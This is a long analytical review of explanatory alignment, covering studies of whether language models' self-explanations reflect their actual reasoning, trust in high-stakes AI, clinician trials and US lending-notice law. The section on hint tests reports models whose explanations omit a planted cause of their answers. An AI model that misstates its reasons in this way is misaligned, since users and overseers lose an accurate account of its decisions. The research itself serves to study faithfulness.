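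gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The result also held when the observers read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

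It is less clear that the explanations helped because they described the models' reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Across the five model families, the replacement explanations kept between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain. The researchers emphasise the remainder, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, since the models' own explanations helped more in every family. But most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to how the original answer was produced, as one would expect if self-explanations were largely theories about what would make such an answer reasonable. Nisbett and Wilson thought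 the same of people's explanations of themselves.

For 6 to 15 per cent of the questions, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Some wrong guesses are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question, but the researchers estimate that this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked.

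In an earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested a more exact kind of explanation. They had seven models make a prediction and then describe a change to the input that would have reversed it. A model might predict heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135 and write that it would have predicted the opposite at 110. The three datasets had only two to four features each, so the researchers could run each model on every possible input and find the smallest change that actually reversed its prediction.

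When the researchers simply asked for a change, the models usually proposed one that worked but was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets. But when asked to describe a house it would value at over $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it gave the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer shows almost nothing about how small a change would be enough to alter the model's valuation. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to work. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the exact smallest change in more than 32 per cent of cases on any dataset.

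These models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. The two studies are compatible. An observer can learn from an explanation that blood pressure counts towards heart disease, which helps with many similar patients, without learning how high the pressure has to be. A doctor who wants to know whether 125 would have changed the prediction should run the model again with 125.

### Comparing explanations with the model's internals

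Prediction tests treat the model as a black box. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, look instead at which words of the question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank covers about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. An attribution method scores the words of the question twice, once for their part in the answer and once for their part in the explanation. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and m is the number of words, the agreement is

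1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's average agreement was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a gradient method. Agreement was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With LIME, the best of five explanations for the same answer averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05, so Admoni and colleagues trained the models to prefer the better ones. This raised the average slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, with similar gains on datasets not used in training. But models trained with LIME scores improved little when measured with the gradient method, and vice versa.

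Admoni and colleagues report "moderate agreement" between the two methods and conclude that each captures a different kind of importance. The methods picked the same explanation as the best match for the answer about 20 per cent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five explanations would do equally well on both counts, so it is hard to know what a high score means. The scores also measure which words influenced the writing of an explanation, not the explanation's content. A model could rely heavily on a word in order to write, falsely, that the word didn't matter.

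*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims in a model's explanation against the model's internal activity. One task uses questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and a good explanation would mention Ingmar Bergman. The method decodes the model's activity while it processes the question, and checks whether the decoded words include the person named in the explanation. For the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, the name appeared in 69 per cent of cases when the answer was right and 60 per cent when it was wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the figures were 51 and 33 per cent.

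This is more direct evidence than the agreement between rankings, but it is imperfect. The decoder may miss a name that is there, and a network could represent "Bergman" without using it if it had learned to associate *Persona* directly with Sweden. Bhan and colleagues describe finding the name as a strong indication that it mattered. For a second task, classification, they also measure the effect of changing the internal activity.

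### When an explanation leaves out a cause

Many earlier tests of self-explanations planted a hint in the question and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that researchers can easily read too much into the result. Before asking multiple-choice questions, he told models that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When he asked four models why they had chosen that option, three attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

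The explanations clearly left out a cause, which could have happened in two ways. The computation that wrote the explanation may never have used the hint, and instead constructed a justification from the answer. Or it may have used the hint without mentioning it, for instance by choosing arguments that supported the expert. Both would produce the same text, so reading more explanations cannot show which happened.

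Looking inside the model does not easily settle the question either. Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of internal activity that encoded which option the expert's hint named. In the most promising case, altering this pattern while the model explained itself changed its output more than altering a random pattern did. He then repeated the procedure with the hints' labels scrambled, so that the resulting pattern could not encode the hint. Altering that pattern reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the apparent evidence came from disturbing the model, regardless of what the pattern encoded. A fourth model passed one such test, but the test compared edits of unequal size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established", since the explanation could have drawn on it by a route he did not test.

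Whether the computation that writes the explanation uses the hint matters to a developer who wants better explanations. If it does, training might get the model to mention the hint; if not, the computation would first need access to it. For a user, the omission is bad in both cases. The distinction also makes no difference to explanatory alignment, because even a justification that drew on the hint and reported it accurately would have played no part in producing the answer.

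Tests with hints are also becoming less informative about the best models, which now mostly ignore the hints. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Anthropic stopped using this kind of test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for that reason. The models in Eftekharizadeh's main comparison had at most 8 billion parameters.

### Whether good predictions are enough

In a summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that researchers should care whether explanations are accurate even when they play no part in producing the answer. They expect improved models to do more reasoning internally before writing anything, so fewer written explanations will help produce the answers. If explanations had to do so to be useful, self-explanations would become less and less useful, however accurate they were.

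This is a good reason not to dismiss justifications. If an explanation reliably predicted how a model would treat other patients, a doctor could use it without knowing how the model had produced it. Even a structural link wouldn't guarantee that an explanation predicts other cases. The bank's model could write a new rule for every applicant, so the $31,000 limit might not apply to the next one. The rule would be dependable only if the bank applied it to every applicant, and then the rule would replace the language model.

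Current self-explanations, however, don't predict well enough to fill this role. The best ones in the 2026 study corrected about a third of the observers' errors, on questions that differed from the original in at most two features. Users also can't tell from an average gain whether the explanation on the screen is one of the misleading ones.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) suggests treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as reports of the model's reasoning. It also says that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems too strong if the explanation is an argument. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and a doctor can check whether a scan shows the fracture that a model cites to support its answer. But checking the scan would not show whether the model had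 also relied on the patient's age.

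## Whether trust in high-stakes predictions requires alignment

Doctors, judges and lenders often have to act on a prediction before anyone can know whether it is right. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe the ability to explain an AI system's predictions as "a precondition for trusting them", and they think that rationalisations badly damage trust. They do not set out the argument step by step, but it seems to need three premises:

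1. People should trust a high-stakes decision only if it has a good justification.
2. A justification counts only if it was the actual basis of the decision.
3. Only alignment guarantees that an explanation gives the actual basis.

The conclusion is that people should trust high-stakes predictions only if they come with aligned explanations. This demanding view implies that a hospital should not trust a diagnostic network that has outperformed the hospital's radiologists for ten years, unless the network builds its predictions from its explanations.

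### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) starts from trust between people. One person trusts another if they believe the other will act in their interest and they accept the risk of being wrong. People trust an AI model to keep a "contract", a specific thing they expect of it, such as correct diagnoses or equal treatment of different races. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract.

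Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one could test this by making the model worse and seeing whether people trust it less. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. Polished programs may well be better on average, since their makers had more money to spend. But if a faulty update ruined the program's accuracy, the screens would look the same and the doctor would trust the program just as much. The doctor's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program is excellent.

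Trust in explanations can be unwarranted for the same reason. A doctor who is reassured because every diagnosis comes with a heatmap, whatever it shows, would also keep trusting the program after the faulty update, even if the heatmap were aligned.

Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a model reasons and seeing that it reasons as it should, as when people trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Those who argue for alignment accept only intrinsic trust.

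Alignment is also not enough for intrinsic trust, because users have to know what good reasoning looks like. A patient might follow every step of a small decision tree for choosing a cancer treatment without knowing whether the steps are sensible. The patient could rely on an oncologist who has checked the tree, but Jacovi and Miller count this as extrinsic trust.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

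Cynthia Rudin addressed a similar problem before the term "explanatory alignment" existed. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) urges developers to build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would be an interpretable model that did the same job, and nobody would need the black box. If the explanation matches the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

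Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and combine them in a way that a linear model cannot capture. An explanation that mentions race could then match the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS computes them.

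This is a good objection to explanations that imitate a model, but not all post-hoc explanations do that. For example, a proof that three test results determine a network's diagnosis is completely true, but it could not replace the network.

Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. It ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. It also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake per defendant is

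1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

A model with three if-then rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. With two inputs, the chance of a mistake in the data entered falls to about 2 per cent.

These are good reasons to prefer the three rules, but they have little to do with alignment. A PiNet with 130 inputs would have as many typing errors as COMPAS, and a black box with two inputs would have few. From a list of COMPAS's inputs, judges could learn that it ignores the current crime. It is harder to decide how much to raise the risk for a serious crime. Weights or rules that stay the same for every defendant would help a judge do this, but a pseudo-linear model's weights change from one defendant to the next.

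Rudin also gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the models helped the team correct problems in the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. This is a strong reason to use interpretable models during development, but a weaker reason to reject a finished black box, because the team could presumably have trained one on the corrected data afterwards. Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out how accurate predictions can be. She had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed one, though the accuracy lost by giving them up varies between tasks.

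Overall, her case supports simple models with fixed rules more than it supports alignment.

### Tested accuracy as a ground for trust

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, whether or not anyone can explain the process. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this view to medical AI, arguing that doctors can have good reason to believe a black box's diagnosis if they have good evidence that the algorithm is reliable.

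Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain and lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing how they worked, and lithium's mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments with convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

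Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency only moves the problem. If a second program explains a black box, users need a reason to believe the second program, which is usually opaque too. This is a fair objection to post-hoc heatmaps but a weaker one to aligned explanations, because users can check that the contributions add up to the prediction. Users still need a reason to trust the coefficients, however. The coefficients come from a network that nobody can follow, so the main evidence for them is that the network's predictions are usually right. People who trust a PiNet therefore depend on its tested accuracy almost as much as people who trust a black box.

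The main reply to reliabilists is that a test measures a model's performance only on cases like those it includes. According to Jacovi and Miller, a test can support trust only if the data are accurate and representative, conditions do not change much over time, and the score measures what users expect of the model. A model can still get an excellent score if any of these assumptions is false.

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives an example of inaccurate data. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model may learn to associate being female with a lower risk. Suppose that 20 out of 100 women have heart failure, but their records show only 10. Measured against those records, a model that reproduces them will score 100 per cent while missing half the women who are ill, and a model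 that identifies all 20 will score only 90 per cent.

The score can also measure the wrong thing. In one case, researchers trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it could have withheld it from asthma patients who needed it.

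A reliabilist can reply that the researchers tested the wrong thing. We trust aspirin because of what happens to people who take it, so the equivalent evidence for a network is how patients fare when their doctors use it. A clinical trial might well have exposed the asthma problem, but only after patients had been harmed. Checking how the model treats asthma is much cheaper and safer than running a trial. An aligned explanation could show this, as long as the effect of asthma was not hidden in another feature's coefficient. A simple post-hoc test that adds asthma to some patients' records and runs the network again could also show it.

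Accuracy on old records is therefore not enough for trust in high-stakes predictions. But the premise that trust always needs a justification seems false. If a network has done well in trials with similar patients and the hospital keeps checking its results, doctors have good reason to trust its predictions even if nobody can explain them.

Durán and Jongsma add that trusting a prediction is not enough to justify acting on it. A doctor may reasonably believe an algorithm's forecast that an operation would extend a patient's life by six months, but the decision to operate also depends on whether the patient wants to spend part of that time recovering from surgery.

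### Whether people meet the same standard

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. This challenges the premise that a justification counts only if it was the actual basis of the decision. The shoppers who praised identical stockings were sincere, but their reasons left out the effect of position, and doctors and judges probably do something similar. If such justifications do not count, we should not trust doctors and judges either.

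One reply is that machines should meet a higher standard than people because they can. Lobet and Chiaromonte take roughly this view when they say that designers have an opportunity to avoid the shortcuts of human reasoning. This seems reasonable, just as we expect a pharmacy scale to weigh powder more accurately than a pharmacist could by hand. It is a reason to prefer aligned models when they are equally good in other ways, but not to distrust every model that lacks alignment, since by that standard we should also distrust every doctor.

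Another reply is that a network repeats its mistakes in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor with a bad habit harms only that doctor's patients, and colleagues may notice. This justifies testing networks more strictly than doctors, but careful trials may be a better test than explanations.

Doctors also have licences and colleagues, and patients can question or sue them. When a judge gives written reasons, an appeal court can examine whether those reasons support the decision without knowing how the judge actually reached it. These safeguards make it more reasonable to trust people, but they mostly test whether a justification is good and do not establish that it was the actual basis of the decision.

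Whether a prediction's actual basis matters depends on what people want to know. A correct calculation is enough to show an engineer that a bridge design is safe, even if the designer chose the design by intuition and did the calculation afterward. That calculation is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the designer's next bridge.

Some decisions are also wrong because of the reasons behind them. A judge who refuses bail because of a defendant's race has wronged the defendant, even if the defendant's criminal record would have justified the refusal. Citing the record afterwards would only make the wrong harder to discover.

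The premise therefore holds for only some high-stakes decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning can still help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. This is plausible if a clinician uses the explanation to find evidence and then checks that evidence. The clinician is then justifying their own decision, which does not require describing how the model reached its prediction.

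The remaining premise, that only alignment guarantees that an explanation gives the actual basis for a prediction, is too strong. An aligned explanation can hide a model's reasons, and some post-hoc methods can reveal them. People also usually accept good evidence without a guarantee. A bank, for example, can get good evidence about what its model uses by testing whether changing applicants' postcodes changes their results.

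### What explanations could add to a decision

The argument from premises is too strong as it stands, but aligned explanations might still help people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value explanations by how much they improve decisions.

They prove that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation that a program computes from the input and the prediction. The reasoner already has both and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome, so the explanation adds no information. The result also covers aligned explanations, because the input determines a pseudo-linear model's coefficients.

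The proof shows that the value of an explanation depends on the limits of the people who use it. Real doctors cannot extract everything that an X-ray reveals about a patient, and an explanation may help them see more of it. Doctors also lack the ideal reasoner's knowledge of how often each combination of findings occurs with each disease, and they are especially likely to be wrong about this when their patients differ from the ones in the training data.

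Guo and colleagues also estimate how much any explanation could help with a particular decision. In their example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy, which scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Taking no biopsy scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they find that making the best possible use of each patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient alike. If a trial found no benefit from explanations for this decision, the researchers could at least rule out a lack of room for improvement as the reason.

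Trials often find little benefit from explanations. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with help from AI.

### Experiments with transparent models

The most direct evidence about alignment comes from a simple task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features, and the same predictions.

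In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments in New York City and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who used the eight-feature black box were in theirs. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, although this would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

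The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. They therefore predicted a very high price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, including $1.05 million for the bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients had all the information they needed to spot the problem, but on average their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who saw a black box.

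Results were similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a black box estimated its price more accurately than people with a transparent model, and people with no model did better than both. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, produced nearly the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the strange layout because the coefficients overloaded them with information. The later experiments fit this explanation. When people estimated the prices before seeing the model, those with a transparent model became better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared. Developers could add such warnings fairly easily, without explaining the prediction.

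These experiments are relevant to structural alignment because the coefficients of a linear model meet all three of Lobet and Chiaromonte's conditions. Participants had a faithful, aligned explanation, and many understood it, but it did not help them rely on the model appropriately. The models were too simple for hidden codes to explain this result.

The experiments compared aligned explanations with no explanation, so they do not show whether aligned explanations are better or worse than post-hoc ones. The participants were also laypeople who received a flat payment, so they lost nothing by making a bad estimate. Jacovi and Miller would say this isn't really a test of trust, because trust requires some risk. A professional with more practice and something to lose might use the coefficients better.

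### Experiments with clinicians

Experiments with clinicians are more realistic, but most test explanations in general. In a 2023 trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination of these. The clinicians diagnosed some patients alone and others with an AI model's predictions. Roughly half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

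The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI, and the predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| Model | Change without heatmaps, percentage points | Change with heatmaps, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

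With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did about 2.3 points better than those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the harm from the biased predictions.

The failure occurred even though the heatmaps showed the bias. The University of Michigan reports that they clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. An aligned heatmap that highlighted the same bones would probably have done no better. The trial did not compare aligned and post-hoc explanations, but it undermines the assumption that clinicians will notice a bad reason once they can see it.

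The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier were much better at noticing the snow. They had all taken a machine learning course, though, and snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. Clinicians looking at a highlighted bone have to work out that it reveals the patient's age and that the model is using age as a shortcut.

Han and colleagues tested whether people care if an explanation is faithful. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors invented heatmaps for chest X-rays and photographs of butterflies. Each heatmap highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and came with a very high or very low score for how faithfully it described the model. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 to 2.

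For doctors who could read the X-rays correctly, highlighting the relevant part of the lung raised the rating by 1.81 points when the heatmap was faithful. It still raised the rating by 1.11 points when the heatmap was unfaithful. High faithfulness raised it by 0.82 points if the heatmap looked medically sensible and by 0.11 points if it didn't, and neither increase was statistically significant. (The threshold was very strict because the study ran 36 tests. The larger increase would have been significant by the usual standard for a single test, so the doctors may not have ignored faithfulness completely.)

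This is worrying because a heatmap that looks sensible but misrepresents the model gives doctors no reason to trust the model. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was significant in only one of four comparisons. The study used invented post-hoc explanations, so it does not test alignment directly. But the doctors mostly disregarded an explicit measure of faithfulness, and they might also disregard an assurance that an explanation is aligned.

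Later reviews are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a recent systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7 per cent) of the studies it assessed. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent when they also had heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant. In another, with 118 participants without medical expertise, explanations that showed how an image would have to change to get a different prediction did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The greater trust is an improvement only if it was warranted, which the satisfaction results do not show.

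Some studies do find that explanations improve accuracy. One of them, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy, even if it would also make them accept bad advice.

None of these experiments compares how aligned and post-hoc explanations of the same predictions affect people. Such an experiment would have to account for users being unable to see whether an explanation is aligned. The same heatmap could be aligned for one network and post-hoc for another, and a doctor who saw only the heatmap would respond the same way in both cases. Alignment can therefore improve people's decisions only if it changes what the explanations contain, or if users learn of it and take it into account.

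### Weaker requirements

A more modest view is that alignment is one ground for trust among several, and that how much it adds depends on how good the other evidence is. An aligned explanation adds little if a network that detects fractures has done well in a trial at the hospital that uses it, and doctors can check its predictions by looking at the scan. It could add more for a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend within five years. Tests of accuracy are less informative there, because mistakes take years to discover and arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol. Evidence about how the model reaches its predictions therefore matters more, although developers would still have to check that the explanation did not hide the real reason.

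Jacovi and Miller suggest a way to measure warranted trust that could show whether explanations help. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, change the model's quality, and measure their trust again. If explanations help, trust should follow the model's quality more closely when people see them. Jabbour's trial did something similar by replacing standard models with biased ones, and the heatmaps made little difference to how well clinicians dealt with the biased models.

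Other requirements depend on how people use the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments about medical AI and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This makes sense because a clinician can catch some of a model's mistakes before they harm anyone. But if a device adjusts a patient's medication overnight, nobody reads an explanation before it acts. An explanation would help engineers design the device and investigators trace failures, but the patient's safety would depend on testing and on limits to how far the device can change the dose.

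The case for alignment is stronger when people can contest a decision. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and cites a short employment history. The applicant proves that the bank's records are missing five years of work, and the bank corrects them and reruns its model. The result is still a refusal, because the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The false explanation led the applicant to waste time disputing the employment records instead of challenging the use of the postcode.

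An ordinary linear model would let the applicant calculate in advance whether correcting the record would be enough, but a pseudo-linear model would not, because the correction could also change the coefficients. To check this, the bank could rerun any model with the corrected record, and could also try a different postcode. Applicants need the actual reasons, but alignment is only one way to provide evidence of them.

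People can need the actual reasons for a prediction even when it is accurate. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagines an AI system that rejects a trans loan applicant whose job is less secure because of discrimination. A loan officer who knew this might accept that the prediction was accurate but approve the loan anyway, refusing to penalize the applicant for other people's discrimination. If the explanation mentioned only "unstable income", the officer would not have the chance to make that choice.

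## Legal duties to state the actual reasons

American law already requires lenders to give applicants something close to the actual reasons for a refusal. A lender that denies credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to an existing account, must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the rules in Regulation B set out the details.

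The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

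Under these rules, the reasons a lender gives must be accurate, whether or not they seem plausible. For example, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Lenders often use a standard checklist of reasons. If the real reason is not on the list, the lender cannot tick the closest one instead, according to an appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

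The rule for lenders that combine a score with a loan officer's judgement is especially similar to explanatory alignment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review. For example, if the score counted a short employment history against the applicant but the officer looked only at existing debts, the refusal notice cannot cite the employment history.

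Loan officers who decide without a score must also state the factors they actually reviewed. Nisbett and Wilson found that people can sincerely give reasons that leave out what influenced them, which suggests that some officers break this rule without knowing it. A lender that uses a scoring model can at least check which factors the model scored.

The law does not require alignment, however. It regulates what the notice contains, not how the lender produces it, so a lender can use a black box and work out the reasons afterwards, as long as they are correct. The notice can also be much less detailed than an aligned explanation. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

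The duty has two main purposes. One is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the reasons are true, because otherwise a lender could discriminate and cite an innocuous reason. The other is to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a passage in which legislators gave examples of useful reasons, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt.

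### The current US rules

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that use complicated models. As Shanklin and colleagues summarise it, the duty to give accurate reasons applies to these lenders in full. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 66 other guidance documents. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

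The duty remains after the circular's withdrawal because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The circular only explained how the duty applied to algorithms. The official interpretation, which requires accuracy, also remains in place.

A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made larger changes to Regulation B. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule eliminated the "effects test", under which lending practices could count as discriminatory because of their results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule did not change the notice duty or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race.

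Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analyses of disparate impact under the Act. Evidence about why a lender refused a particular person therefore becomes more important. Accurate notices may now matter more because the reasons they state are part of that evidence.

Colorado will impose a different kind of duty from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This should help customers find errors, but a complete list of the data doesn't show which items mattered. For a model with as many inputs as COMPAS, the list would have more than 130 entries.

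### Choosing the principal reasons

A lender can know exactly how its model works and still not know which reasons to put in the notice. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing them, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues examine this procedure, which groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

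In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a model calculates the log-odds of default, a score that rises with the probability of default. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the score only when they occur together. Delinquency (late or missed payments) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

The Shapley method switches the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's. Whichever of the first two factors is switched later adds the whole 4. Each is the later one in half of the possible orders, so each gets a share of 2.

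| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in the score from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would lower the score more.

Suppose, using further numbers that are not in the paper, that the total score is 1.5, which means an 82 per cent chance of default, and that the lender refuses anyone whose chance is above 10 per cent. If the utilisation figure is a mistake, correcting it lowers the score to −2.5 and the chance of default to 8 per cent, so the lender would approve the loan. Correcting only the delinquency would leave the chance at 18 per cent, and correcting only the inquiries would leave it at 27 per cent. An applicant who relied on the notice would check the delinquency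 and the inquiries, neither of which could change the decision on its own, and would have no reason to check the utilisation figure.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem here but not in general. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a model might apply a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. The words "superb" and "moving" were related in the same way in the film review. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's educational purpose counts against the Shapley ranking in the first case but does not supply a rule to replace it.

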